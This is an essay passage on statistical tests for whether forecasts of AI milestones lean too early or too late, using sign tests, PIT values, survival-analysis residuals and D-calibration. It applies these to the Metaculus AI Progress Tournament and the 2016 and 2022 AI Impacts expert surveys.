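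Lists of failed predictions have a more basic problem. Before an event has happened, the only forecasts that can have failed are those whose dates have passed, and every one of them was too early. Imagine 100 forecasts spread evenly from 2020 to 2060 for an event that will happen in 2040. Together they are balanced. In 2030, a critic could truthfully list 25 failures, all of them too early, and nobody could yet show that any of the others was too late. (A list of things AI did sooner than expected is just as lopsided the other way.)

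Money can also encourage early dates. An AI company can attract investors and staff more easily if they believe its most valuable product is close, and Anthropic, for example, has publicly predicted powerful AI by early 2027. Such interests affect forecasts in other fields too. In one set of yen–dollar forecasts, people in different industries leaned toward the exchange rate that would help their own employers. But an interest in a forecast doesn't make it wrong, and AI companies see unreleased results before anyone else, which is a reason to give their dates some weight.

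Publicity can favour late dates as well as early ones. *Rational bias in macroeconomic forecasts*, by Bennett, Geoum and Laster, presents an economic model in which employers pay forecasters partly for accuracy and partly for the attention they bring when they turn out to be right. Forecasters with identical information then make different predictions, because they gain more from being right when few others are. Those whose pay depends most on publicity stray furthest from the consensus. If the consensus were 2035, such a forecaster might predict 2028 or 2060.

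AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) considers these effects together and concludes that AI forecasts are probably decades too early, and that the choice of forecasters matters more than publication. This was a reasonable reading of a small body of evidence, but that evidence only compares groups of forecasters with each other, not their dates with the arrival of human-level AI. Many forecasts of narrower milestones have also now been scored as too late.

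Later surveys have dealt with one part of the problem, which is bias in who chooses to respond. Only 15% of the researchers invited to the 2023 survey took part, so people with strong views about AI's future might have been overrepresented. To limit this, Grace and colleagues paid participants and revealed little about the subject in advance. They found no sign of a participation bias large enough to change the results much, and only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought extensively about when smarter-than-human AI would arrive. These checks cannot detect whether optimists were more likely to become AI researchers, because everyone invited was already in the field.

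### Pressure toward later dates

People who expect AI soon often argue that the stronger pressures push forecasts toward later dates. Predicting that machines will shortly outdo humans at everything can make a scientist sound like a crank, while "not for many decades" sounds sober. A researcher who says 2030 may also have to face her colleagues in 2031, whereas if she says 2080 she will probably have retired before that year comes. If AI arrives early, few people will care that her forecast was wrong. In the formula, her penalty for being too early is therefore larger than her penalty for being too late. If it is three times as large, she will state her 75th percentile and be too late three times in four.

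Caution can also push forecasts later, even when forecasters aren't worried about their reputations. Someone who knows that researchers in the 1960s promised too much may add years to her own estimate to avoid repeating their mistake. This improves her estimate only if it would otherwise have been too early.

Relying on past trends also makes forecasts too late if progress is speeding up. In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, 60% of respondents said progress in their area had been faster in the second half of their time working on it, and 17% said the first half. The survey's straight-line projection of 19 years to human-level performance did not include this acceleration. If the acceleration continued, 19 years would be too late for those areas, provided that respondents had judged the remaining distance correctly. But people easily underestimate the last stretch, which would bias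 the projection toward early dates.

### Do people expect AI just before they die?

Forecasters may be biased toward dates within their own lifetimes. Pattie Maes, a computer scientist at MIT, once collected public predictions of when people would be able to upload their minds into computers, and compared the dates with the years the predictors would turn seventy. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* repeats the story that they matched in every case. Kevin Kelly of *Wired* magazine proposed a "law" that people predict wonderful technologies for about the end of their own lives, but nobody had kept Maes's data.

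In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) tested whether predicted dates for human-level AI cluster around the predictor's expected death. They used the original MIRI collection of 95 predictions. Armstrong reduced each prediction to a single date, taking the midpoint when the predictor had given a range. For 55 of them, he and Sotala could estimate how long the predictor would live. Only 12 of these dates (22%) fell within five years of the predictor's expected death. About 9 would have done so by chance if the dates had been spread evenly over the thirty years on either side of death, so 12 is little evidence of clustering.

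The cleaned collection supports the same conclusion. AI Impacts removed duplicates, survey summaries and other unsuitable entries, leaving 65 predictions, and found a correlation of −0.017 between a predictor's age and the predicted wait. If people placed AI at the end of their lives, thirty-year-olds would predict much longer waits than sixty-year-olds, and the correlation would be strongly negative. Neither test rules out a vaguer kind of wishful thinking, in which people of every age hope for AI in about twenty years. AI Impacts suggests that the law may hold for mind uploading, because uploading might save the predictor from dying.

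Armstrong and Sotala found a cluster of predictions 16 to 25 years ahead. It contained 21 of the 62 predictions they attributed to experts and 13 of the 33 they attributed to non-experts, and they concluded that expertise made no visible difference. *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace 2016) explains why this comparison was a mistake, and both men agree. The spreadsheet column they had used recorded whether a prediction rested on expert authority, and several people, including Kurzweil, were counted in both groups. Armstrong then sorted the predictors by occupation. Predictions of a 10-to-25-year wait made up 54% of the total for AGI researchers and 47% for futurists, but only 27% for other AI researchers and 13% for everyone else.

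The old joke that AI is always twenty years away fits some groups much better than others. Even in those groups, a habit of saying "twenty years" doesn't always lead to errors in the same direction. Anyone who said it in 1970 or 1990 predicted AI too early, but someone who said it in 2010, with no more thought, may turn out to be about right.

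## Tests on forecasts that have all come due

The easiest forecasts to test are answers to fixed-date questions whose date has passed. Suppose a website asks in 2024 what the best AI score on a coding benchmark (a standard set of test problems) will be at the end of 2025. That question comes due on 31 December 2025 however fast AI progresses, so an analyst who scores every question that has come due gets a fair sample. Date questions, which ask when AI will reach a milestone, don't give a fair sample, because the milestones AI reaches soonest can be scored first.

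As with time horizons, a forecast of a benchmark score implies a date for reaching that score. The implied date was too late if the best score was above the median forecast, and too early if it was below. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives an example of each. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, the median forecast was 88% but the best model reached 81%, so the implied date was too early. On Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, forecasters underestimated the best score, so their implied dates were too late.

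To convert the seven-point miss into months, we would need to know how fast scores were rising, but to test for balance we need only the direction of the miss. A company's market value can pass a level in March and fall back below it by June, which a record score can't do, so a forecast of market value doesn't imply a date in the same way.

### Counting the errors on each side

The simplest test is the sign test, which counts how many outcomes fell above the forecaster's medians and how many fell below, ignoring the size of the errors. If her forecasts are balanced and the errors are independent, each outcome is equally likely to fall above or below her median, and the chance that exactly k of n outcomes fall above is C(n,k)/2ⁿ, where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k questions out of n.

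Suppose 15 of 20 scores come in higher than forecast. Of the 1,048,576 possible sequences of 20 coin tosses, 21,700 (2.1%) contain at least 15 heads. An analyst who would have been equally interested in 15 scores below forecast has to double that, which gives a two-sided probability of about 4%. By the usual 5% convention, this is evidence of a lean, while 14 of 20, at about 12%, is not. Five errors out of five in the same direction have a probability of about 6%, so five questions are too few to meet the convention. Six out of six, at about 3%, would meet it.

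Passing the test is weak evidence of balance when there are few questions. If 70% of a forecaster's implied dates are too late in the long run, a set of 20 will include 15 or more that are too late only 42% of the time.

Tests that use the size of the errors can detect a lean from fewer forecasts, but when errors are skewed they can also find one that isn't there. Campbell and Ghysels (1995), in *An Empirical Analysis of the Canadian Budget Process*, had only about 17 years of government budget forecasts, so they first compared tests on simulated sets of 20 errors. When the errors followed a bell curve, the sign test detected a lean a little less often than the standard t-test on the average error. When the errors were skewed but had a median of zero, the t-test raised too many false alarms, and so did the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks errors by size. Waiting times for AI events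 are also skewed. The forecaster from earlier always states her correct median of 4 years, but events arrive 2.6 years later than that on average, so a t-test on enough of her forecasts would wrongly find that she leans early.

The sign test also doesn't require the errors to resemble one another. *Nonparametric Tests for Bias in Estimates and Forecasts*, a US Census Bureau paper, uses a form of it for that reason. A mathematics benchmark and the price of computing power have little in common, but each can come out above or below its forecast median.

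### The PIT value

The sign test treats an outcome just above the median in the same way as one that the forecaster considered almost impossible. If she gave a full predictive distribution, the analyst can do better with the PIT value (short for probability integral transform), which is the probability she had given to outcomes at or below the one that occurred. Write F(x) for the probability she gave to a result of x or lower, and y for the actual result. Then the PIT value is

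u = F(y)

If a forecaster gave a 70% chance to a score of 81% or lower, and the score turns out to be 81%, the PIT value is 0.70. An outcome at her median has a PIT value of 0.50.

When her probabilities are right, PIT values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. To see why, pick any probability p, and let x be the score for which F(x) = p. The PIT value is at or below p exactly when the outcome is at or below x, and if her probabilities are right that happens with probability p:

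P(u ≤ p) = P(y ≤ x) = p

So a tenth of her PIT values should be below 0.1, half should be below 0.5, and in general a fraction p should be below p. Balance requires this only for p = 1/2.

Diebold, Gunther and Tay (1998), in *Evaluating Density Forecasts with Applications to Financial Risk Management*, prove that if a forecaster learns each outcome before making the next forecast, and all her distributions are correct, her PIT values are independent as well as evenly spread. AI forecasts usually overlap in time, which breaks this independence. In an example from Knüppel (2011), *Evaluating the calibration of multi-step-ahead density forecasts using raw moments*, if July's inflation is far above a forecast made in January, August's will probably be far above a forecast made in February. The probabilities in this section all assume independent errors, so they overstate the evidence when forecasts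 overlap.

Diebold and colleagues also show that the correct distribution serves all users best, although users who weigh early and late errors differently may disagree about which of two wrong distributions is better. It therefore helps to ask forecasters for the whole distribution. A forecaster who thinks being late is three times as bad as being early has a reason to shift a single date, but not a distribution, since anyone can read off the percentile that suits them.

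Forecasts in whole numbers need a small adjustment. Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone a 45% chance of happening before 2030 and a 15% chance of happening during 2030, and it happens that year. The PIT value could be anything from 0.45 to 0.60. *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* (2022), the guide to a software package for scoring forecasts, describes the usual solution, which is to draw a value at random from that range. Without this step, even perfect forecasts would produce unevenly distributed PIT values.

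### What a lean looks like

A histogram of PIT values can separate a lean from overconfidence. The table shows the percentage of PIT values that would fall in each fifth of the scale for four forecasters who answer level questions with bell curves. Three of them make an error. One puts her curve half a standard deviation too low, one assumes half the true spread, and one assumes double the true spread.

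| Forecaster | 0–0.2 | 0.2–0.4 | 0.4–0.6 | 0.6–0.8 | 0.8–1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Levels too low | 9 | 14 | 18 | 23 | 37 |
| Range too narrow | 34 | 11 | 10 | 11 | 34 |
| Range too wide | 5 | 26 | 39 | 26 | 5 |

*Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) associates a triangle with a biased forecast, a U with one that is too narrow and a hump with one that is too wide. A forecaster who is both overconfident and biased produces a lopsided U, as most people forecasting AI probably will.

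The shapes are hard to make out in small samples. With 20 forecasts and five bars, a calibrated forecaster can expect four PIT values per bar, but will often get one bar with only one value and another with seven. Gneiting and colleagues, who had 5,136 wind-speed forecasts, consider 10 or 20 bars generally adequate for large samples. For small samples, it is better to plot the share of PIT values at or below each level, alongside the straight line expected from a calibrated forecaster.

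A flat histogram can hide bias even in a huge sample. Gneiting and colleagues simulate an example from the meteorologist Hamill, in which a master forecaster assigns each task to one of three students at random. One student always forecasts half a standard deviation too high, another half a standard deviation too low, and the third uses a range 30% too wide. The pooled histogram from 10,000 forecasts still looks flat, because in the long run the share of PIT values below any level differs from the ideal by at most a third of a percentage point. An analyst who plotted a separate histogram for each student would easily find all three faults.

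If some groups of forecasts lean strongly early and others lean strongly late, the combined histogram is U-shaped, which an analyst may mistake for overconfidence. Weaker opposite leans can cancel out and leave the histogram flat, which an analyst may mistake for good calibration. Hamill's *Interpretation of rank histograms for verifying ensemble forecasts* warns against both mistakes. The only protection is to sort the forecasts into groups that might lean differently, preferably before looking at the results.

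### The direction flips between dates and levels

A high PIT value means that progress was faster than forecast on a level question, but slower than forecast on a date question. Suppose a forecaster gives a 90% chance that the best score on a benchmark at the end of 2027 will be below 80%, and on the last day of 2027 a model reaches exactly 80%. Her PIT value for the level is 0.90. If the question had been when a model would first reach 80%, the same beliefs would have given a 10% chance to that day or earlier, so her PIT value for the date would be 0.10. For a record that cannot fall, the two values always add up to 1. Both show that she expected AI to reach 80% later than it did.

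| Question | High PIT value | Low PIT value |
|---|---|---|
| When will AI reach this level? | Date too early | Date too late |
| What level will AI reach by this date? | Implied date too late | Implied date too early |

Measures on which lower is better, such as an error rate, behave like dates, because a low value means fast progress. A simple rule is to replace u with 1 − u for every level question on which higher is better. A high u then always means that the forecast was too early.

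Skipping this step can make a consistently biased forecaster look balanced. For example, if a forecaster is far too late on ten date questions and ten level questions, her uncorrected PIT values will cluster near 0 for the dates and near 1 for the levels. Their average will be about 0.5 and their histogram will be U-shaped, so she will seem balanced and overconfident even though all 20 of her errors are in the same direction.

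### Which test detects a lean best

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test is the best-known test of whether PIT values are evenly spread. For every level p, the analyst compares the share of PIT values at or below p with p, and takes the largest gap. To be significant at the 5% level, the gap has to exceed about 0.29 with 20 forecasts and about 0.16 with 69. Because any kind of unevenness can produce a gap, a significant result doesn't show what is wrong with the forecasts. Diebold and colleagues therefore prefer to look at the histogram first and use formal tests as a supplement.

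The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test is also weak. *An evaluation of tests of distributional forecasts* (2003) compares five tests on forecasts with faults in their average, spread or shape, and this one was the least likely to detect the faults. De Gooijer (2006), in *Power of the Neyman Smooth Test for Evaluating Multivariate Forecast Densities*, also finds that it lacks power. He recommends the smooth test, which the statistician Jerzy Neyman devised in 1937, and cites an earlier review that also recommends smooth tests over the alternatives.

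Neyman's test has separate components for different faults, and the one that detects a lean is very simple. Evenly spread PIT values have a mean of 1/2 and a variance of 1/12. If ū is the mean of n PIT values, then

z = (ū − 1/2) × √(12n)

follows roughly a standard bell curve when the forecasts are calibrated, and a value beyond about ±1.96 is significant at the 5% level. With 20 forecasts, that means a mean PIT value below 0.37 or above 0.63. Another component measures how far the PIT values lie from the middle, and so detects ranges that are too narrow or too wide.

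Coverage tests need only a few percentiles, which is all that many surveys collect. If a forecaster gives 80% ranges, about 16 of 20 outcomes should fall inside them, and a calibrated forecaster will have 12 or fewer inside only 3% of the time. An analyst can also test a single percentile this way. About 2 of 20 outcomes should fall below the forecaster's 10th percentiles, and about 10 should fall below the medians. The check on the medians is the same as the sign test.

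The next table gives the chance that each test reports a problem in 20 independent forecasts, for the bell-curve forecasters described above.

| Test | Calibrated | Levels too low | Range too narrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean PIT value | 5% | 58% | 14% |
| Sign test | 4% | 38% | 4% |
| Coverage of the 80% range | 3% | 11% | 91% |

The test on the mean PIT value is the best of these at detecting a lean toward early or late error, and total coverage is nearly useless for it. Shifting the forecasts earlier by half a standard deviation lowers coverage only from 80% to 75%, because the range gains outcomes at one end while losing them at the other. The direction of the misses is more informative, since after this shift about 22% of outcomes lie above the range and only 4% below. But 20 forecasts will produce only about five misses, and even if all five are on the same side, the result is not quite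 significant.

The 14% in the last column comes from a flaw in the test on the mean. The forecaster whose range is too narrow is balanced, but her PIT values pile up at both ends, so the formula understates how much their mean varies and she fails too often. An analyst can largely correct this by estimating the variance from her actual PIT values instead of assuming 1/12. The sign test doesn't have this problem because it depends only on her medians. It makes sense to run both tests and, if only the test on the mean is significant, to check the histogram for overconfidence before reporting a lean.

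An analyst who has only the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of each forecast can still run an approximate test on the mean PIT value. Each outcome falls into one of four slots and is given the PIT value at the middle of its slot: 0.05, 0.30, 0.70 or 0.95. For a calibrated forecaster, these values still average 0.5, but their variance is 0.0725 instead of 1/12 (about 0.083).

### The Metaculus AI Progress Tournament

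An early application of PIT values to AI forecasts used a tournament on Metaculus, a forecasting website. Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Progress discussion* lists three rounds between December 2020 and April 2021 and $50,000 in prizes, including those for an essay contest. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, commissioned the questions and published Javier Prieto's analysis of the results in July 2023. By June 2023, 69 of the 111 questions had resolved unambiguously. Some of the others were still open by design. Metaculus had told entrants in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020) that some questions would resolve only after the judging, usually because they covered events more than two years away.

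Prieto calculated the PIT value of Metaculus's combined forecast when each question closed. He reversed the values for measures such as perplexity, which gauges how poorly a language model predicts text, so that a high PIT value always meant faster progress than expected. (This is the opposite of the date convention above, but either works if used consistently.) Across all 69 questions, he found no evidence that the forecasts systematically overestimated or underestimated progress, and a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test found no significant difference between the PIT values and an even spread.

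The results differed when he divided the questions by subject. Forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks, so their implied dates were too late. They had overestimated computing power, such as the performance per dollar of the best graphics chips, and the number of new papers in various branches of machine learning. Their forecasts on economic questions, such as the market value of technology companies, were slightly too high, but chance could explain the difference.

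Prieto calculated a 95% confidence interval for each group's mean PIT value, estimating the variance from the data. The interval for benchmarks did not overlap with those for computing power or papers, and it overlapped with the one for economics by only two percentage points. In a regression, the mean PIT value for benchmarks was also higher than those for the other three groups, and in each case chance alone would produce a difference that large less than 1% of the time.

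Opposite leans can cancel out when questions are pooled. Suppose 15 of 20 benchmark scores come in above the median forecast, but only 5 of 20 computing figures do. If outcomes were equally likely to fall above or below the median, a split at least this uneven would occur about 4% of the time in each group. Together, the groups have 20 outcomes above and 20 below, so the pooled record shows no lean. The tournament's pooled result of no lean also depends on the mix of questions. If the organisers had written more questions about benchmarks and fewer about papers, the same forecasters might well have appeared to lean late.

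The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test may also have missed an excess of very low outcomes in the pooled data. According to Open Philanthropy, when a forecast was too optimistic about progress, the outcome was more likely to fall below the forecast's 10th percentile than between the 10th and the 50th. For a calibrated forecaster, only a fifth of the outcomes below the median should be that low. If 30 of the 69 forecasts were too optimistic, at least 16 outcomes would have fallen below the 10th percentile. A calibrated forecaster would expect about 7, and would see 16 or more roughly one time in a thousand. The gap between the observed and expected shares would be only 0.13 at that point, below the 0.16 required for the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to detect miscalibration with 69 forecasts. A coverage test on the 10th percentile would have detected the excess.

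Prieto raises the possibility that AI was improving faster than people expected while its effects on the world lagged behind, but gives good reasons to doubt it. Some of the computing questions concerned a list of the world's top supercomputers, which mostly run numerical simulations and have little to do with AI. The number of papers that appear in six months may depend more on conference deadlines than on growth in the field. For timelines, the direction of the errors on benchmark questions is more relevant, because benchmarks measure what AI can do and a record score, unlike a count of papers, has an implied date.

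The forecasts were also not very good. They averaged 0.70 on a logarithmic score that gives zero for spreading probability evenly over the allowed range, compared with 2.17 for all Metaculus questions with numerical answers. About 30% did worse than the even spread. Forecasts in an earlier Metaculus series, made by a mix of top forecasters and AI safety experts, scored 1.77 on numerical questions and also showed no lean. But only 11 of those questions had resolved, far too few to check whether the forecasts leaned in opposite directions on different subjects.

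These results are dated. Every question in the analysis came due before mid-2023, most of them before or very soon after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and later tournaments and surveys provide newer evidence. The forecasts were also short-range. Prieto found no sign that forecasts made about two years ahead scored worse than those made less than a year ahead, but that is a narrow range from which to judge forecasts of events in the 2040s.

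## Tests while some milestones have not yet happened

The AI forecasts that people care about most may not be possible to check for decades. An analyst who doesn't want to wait can score forecasts of milestones that AI has already reached, but simply counting the errors so far will make almost any forecaster appear to predict dates that are too late.

Suppose a forecaster's median date for a milestone is 2035. If AI reaches it in 2028, we learn that year that her date was too late. If AI doesn't reach it until 2045, nobody can show that her date was too early until 2035 has passed. Statisticians call a milestone that hasn't happened yet "censored", because the analyst knows only that the wait is longer than the time elapsed so far.

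The effect can be very large. Suppose a forecaster has 32 milestones, each with the lognormal wait used earlier (a median of 4 years and a sigma of 1), and her beliefs are exactly right. After two years, AI will have reached about eight of them, all before her median dates, so about eight forecasts count as too late and none as too early. Just before the end of the fourth year, about sixteen count as too late and still none as too early. A day later, her median dates for the remaining milestones have passed, so those forecasts count as too early, and the two counts are about equal.

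### Alexander's two counts

In 2023, Alexander scored the 32 milestones in AI Impacts' 2016 and 2022 surveys, which range from folding laundry to writing a bestselling novel. By his count, the 2016 respondents dated six milestones too early and six too late, an accuracy he called "mind-boggling". The 2022 respondents dated nine too late and none too early. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) cites the same early arrivals as part of a persistent pattern of breakthroughs coming sooner than researchers expect.

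The earliest median date in the 2022 survey was 2024, for beating the best human players of the video game Angry Birds. Every other median was 2025 or later, so none of these forecasts could count as too early in 2023.

The 2016 count has the same problem. All six of the forecasts that Alexander scored as too late had medians of 2026, so they could not yet have counted as too early. A fair count would include only milestones whose median dates had passed, because that rule selects them by forecast and not by outcome. Nine of the 2016 medians fell in 2022 or earlier:

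| Milestone | 2016 median | Year reached, according to Alexander |
|---|---|---|
| Win at the World Series of Poker | 2019 | 2019 |
| Beat the best StarCraft players | 2020 | Outstanding |
| Beat the best Angry Birds players | 2020 | Outstanding |
| Group unfamiliar objects into classes | 2020.5 | 2021 |
| Beat novices at half of Atari games after 20 minutes' training | 2021 | Outstanding |
| Sort very long lists | 2021 | 2022 |
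| Answer factual questions better than an expert | 2021 | 2022 |
| Fold laundry | 2021.5 | Outstanding |
| Provide telephone banking | 2022 | Outstanding |

None of the nine milestones came sooner than forecast. If the forecasts for all eight apart from poker count as too early, the sign test gives a probability of 0.8%. (Alexander counted only six, perhaps because he treated some of the small gaps as on time.) If the three gaps of a year or less count as ties, the remaining five forecasts were all too early, and the probability is 6%. So the fair count suggests, if anything, that the forecasts lean early, although it covers only waits of about six years or less.

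### What remains of nine to none

Alexander also reports that eight of the nine events fell outside the range the 2022 respondents had given, meaning that the respondents had put the chance of such an early arrival below 10%. This is real evidence, but the relevant proportion is eight out of 32, not eight out of nine, because anything that happens within a year of a forecast will usually have looked unlikely, even to a calibrated forecaster. However long anyone waits, only about a tenth of a calibrated forecaster's milestones will arrive before their 10% dates, or about three out of 32. If the milestones are independent, the chance of eight or more arriving that early is about 1.2%.

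However, three of the nine had already happened when the survey opened in June 2022. Grace and colleagues kept every task from 2016 in the list, whether or not AI could already do it. A poker program had beaten top players in 2019, but the median respondent expected this in 2027. AI had met the milestones for grouping objects and writing simple Python code in 2021, but respondents expected both in 2025.

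These answers can't show whether people's forecasts of the future lean early or late, so a test should leave them out. Of the remaining 29 milestones, probably five arrived earlier than the range, and the chance of at least that many is 16%. This calculation favors the respondents because it allows for every arrival before a 10% date, including dates that were still in the future in 2023.

Respondents may have been confused by old achievements on the list. Alexander checks this with five milestones that AI hadn't reached during the survey, but that his judges thought ChatGPT had met about three months after it closed. Respondents still expected these to take between four and ten years. I find this fairly convincing evidence that they didn't know how close AI was to reaching them. It is weaker evidence of a general lean toward late forecasts, because the release of a single system accounts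 for all five.

### Comparing the observed and expected numbers

When some milestones have not yet happened, the analyst can compare the number that happened by the scoring day, O, with the number expected by then if the forecasts were right, E. To calculate E, the analyst adds up the probabilities, p, that the forecaster gave to each milestone happening by that day.

Suppose a forecast gave each of ten milestones a 10% chance of happening by today, so that the expected number is one. If the milestones are independent, four or more will happen only about 1.3% of the time, so four would be good evidence that the forecast dates were too late. Milestones that have not happened are also evidence. If the forecast had given each milestone a 60% chance, the expected number would be six, and two or fewer would be equally good evidence that the dates were too early.

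With unequal probabilities, the analyst can use

z = (O − E) / √(Σ p(1 − p))

which roughly follows a standard bell curve when there are enough milestones. The count is no longer biased toward finding late dates, but it may still be unable to detect early ones. With ten milestones at 10% each, none will happen 35% of the time, so even a score of zero says very little.

The result depends heavily on the probability forecasters gave each milestone of happening by the scoring date. Six of the 29 milestones in the 2022 survey had happened by the time Alexander scored them. If respondents had given each a 10% chance by then, the probability of six or more happening would be 6%. At 5% each, it would be 0.3%. Surveys usually collect only three points on each forecaster's probability curve, so the analyst has to interpolate to get the probability for the scoring date. For this survey, the averaged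 curves that Grace and colleagues fitted give a probability for any day.

Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, made this comparison for the earlier survey. The survey called a task feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could do it within a year of choosing to. Levermore therefore read off the probabilities at five and a half years and checked what AI had done by six and a half. His estimates were:

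| Estimated chance | Milestones | Expected number |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4 | 0.2 |
| 15% | 14 | 2.1 |
| 30% | 6 | 1.8 |
| 55% | 5 | 2.8 |
| 80% | 2 | 1.6 |
| 90% | 1 | 0.9 |
| Total | 32 | 9.4 |

Levermore judged that AI had reached ten of the milestones. The formula gives a standard deviation of 2.2, so ten is almost exactly the number the respondents expected. This supports balance much better than Alexander's count of six errors in each direction, although Levermore estimated the probabilities by eye.

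Levermore also tried lengthening and shortening every predicted wait for a milestone. In the version he revised for AI Impacts, the forecasts have a Brier score of 0.21. This score is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), so lower is better. Multiplying every wait by 1.5 raised the score to 0.26, and dividing every wait by 1.5 raised it to 0.29. If the forecasts had been strongly biased toward early or late dates, one of these changes should have improved the score. However, Levermore mostly rounded each probability down to 10%, 50% or 90% for this calculation, so a small shift in a date could change a forecast from 10% to 50%.

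### Adding up the hazard

Comparing the observed and expected numbers of events leaves out when each event happened. Survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with waiting times, has a version of this comparison that also uses the dates. Doctors use survival analysis to study how long patients live, and many patients are still alive when a study ends.

An event's hazard is its chance of happening per unit of time, given that it hasn't happened yet. Suppose that every month a forecaster gives each outstanding milestone a 2% chance of happening that month. If 30 milestones stay outstanding all year, she has in effect predicted 30 × 12 × 0.02 = 7.2 events. Once a milestone happens, it stops adding to her total.

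If F(t) is the probability she gave to the event happening by time t, the total hazard up to then, called the cumulative hazard, is

Λ(t) = −ln(1 − F(t))

A milestone's martingale residual is 1 if it has happened, or 0 if it hasn't, minus the cumulative hazard up to the day it happened or the scoring day, whichever came first. (A martingale is a running total whose expected next change is always zero.) A positive sum across milestones suggests that the dates are too late, and a negative sum suggests that they are too early. Here are four milestones:

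| Outcome | Chance she had given by that day | Cumulative hazard | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happened | 5% | 0.05 | +0.95 |
| Happened | 60% | 0.92 | +0.08 |
| Outstanding | 30% | 0.36 | −0.36 |
| Outstanding | 80% | 1.61 | −1.61 |

Two events happened and the forecasts implied 2.9, so the residuals add up to −0.9. An analyst with many milestones can judge the size of a total by dividing it by the square root of the implied number. Here that gives about −0.5, which is no evidence that the forecasts lean early or late.

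The residual averages zero when the forecasts are right. Each PIT value, u, is then uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, so the cumulative hazard, −ln(1 − u), follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 1. Counting the hazard only up to the scoring day, c, lowers its mean to 1 − exp(−Λ(c)), which equals F(c). F(c) is also the average number of events per milestone by that day, so the two cancel in the residual.

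A milestone can add at most 1 to the total, however early it comes, but it can subtract much more. The 2016 respondents were 90% sure that AI would beat people at Angry Birds by 2023. That milestone has not happened yet, and it would take at least three early arrivals to offset its residual of about −2.3.

### Questions that can resolve early

Some fixed-date questions have the same bias as outstanding milestones. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a 2025 survey in which a quarter of the experts gave an 81% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem (one of seven famous problems in mathematics) by 2040, while another quarter gave only 30%. Such a question can resolve "yes" on any day before the deadline, but it can't resolve "no" until 2040. Any "by 2040" questions that have resolved so far must therefore have resolved "yes".

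Scoring the experts fairly requires the probability that each gave to a solution by the scoring day, which the survey didn't collect. Suppose a solution comes one year after the survey. If the hazard is constant for 15 years, a forecast of 81% by 2040 implies about 10% in the first year, and a forecast of 30% implies about 2%. The residuals are roughly 0.9 and 0.98, so the solution would barely distinguish between the two groups. A constant hazard is also a doubtful assumption for anyone who expects progress to speed up.

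A forecast of the highest value reached by a deadline can also be proved too low before that deadline, but not too high. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, the public's median forecast for the longest 80% time horizon by the end of the year was 3 hours, and the experts' was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, METR measured a model at 3 hours and 6 minutes, which showed that the public's forecast was too low more than seven months before the end of the year.

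### PIT values for outstanding milestones

Haider, Hoehn and colleagues (2018) at the University of Alberta adapted the PIT histogram to censored data in *Effective Ways to Build and Evaluate Individual Survival Distributions*. They call their test D-calibration, short for distributional calibration. As with ordinary PIT values, a tenth of the outcomes should fall into each tenth of the probability scale. The analyst adds up the outcomes in each of these ten bins and uses a chi-squared test to check whether the totals differ from the expected totals by more than chance would explain.

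A milestone that hasn't happened has no PIT value yet, but its value will exceed the probability the forecaster gave to it happening by now. The method spreads the milestone evenly over the remaining range. For example, if the forecaster gave a 75% chance, the PIT value must lie between 0.75 and 1. One fifth of that range is below 0.8, so the bin from 0.7 to 0.8 gets 0.2 of a milestone, and the bins from 0.8 to 0.9 and from 0.9 to 1 get 0.4 each.

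Haider and colleagues point out that the test is weakened by milestones given almost no chance of having happened yet, because each one gets spread over nearly every bin. Many such milestones will make the histogram look flat regardless of the others. Their medical results fit this. All six models they tried passed on the two datasets where more than 80% of patients were censored, but three failed on the dataset where only 17% were.

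The 2022 survey would have the same problem. If each of the 29 milestones again had a 5% chance of happening by 2023, the six that happened would all go in the lowest bin, and the other 23 would be spread over the range above 5%. The lowest bin would then have 7.2 milestones where 2.9 are expected, but the chi-squared test gives a probability of about 62%, so the forecasts pass easily. Comparing the observed and expected numbers of milestones for the same data gave 0.3%. D-calibration can be useful once most milestones have happened, but before then, comparing those numbers is a better way to check whether forecasts lean early or late.

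D-calibration also assumes that the scoring day does not depend on the events. A critic who decides to score a survey because a remarkable system has just come out is more likely to find that the forecast dates were too late, so the analyst should choose the day in advance.

### Theorem-proving and the long forecasts

The milestones with the most distant dates had little effect on the 2023 scores. The 2016 median forecast for AI proving theorems fit for a top mathematics journal was 2066, and the 2022 median was 2037. Even in 2023, respondents expected AI to write a bestselling novel 20 years before it could prove such theorems. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture about distances between points that Paul Erdős had posed in 1946, as The Decoder reported in "OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...". The theorem milestone can reasonably be counted as reached, which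 makes the 2016 date 40 years too late and the 2022 date 11 years too late.

This adds only one event to a count, but it shows that a survey's forecasts can look balanced on the first ten milestones and be far too late on the hardest ones, which nobody could score at the time.

Nobody seems to have published a full scoring of the 2016 list since 2023, although one would now be much more informative. Fifteen of the median dates Alexander used fell in 2026, so 28 of the 32 have now arrived. In the original report by Grace and colleagues, whose figures combine the two question wordings, respondents expected 20 of the 32 milestones within ten years. Anyone scoring the list now would first have to choose between these two sets of dates.

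### How judges can create a lean

All these tests depend on someone deciding what AI has done. A strict judge counts fewer milestones as reached, which makes forecasts look too early, while a lenient judge makes the same forecasts look too late. Levermore was 90% confident that the true number of milestones reached was between 7 and 15. Seven would be about one standard deviation below his expected number, which would not be surprising. Fifteen would be 2.6 standard deviations above it, which would be good evidence that the respondents' dates were too late.

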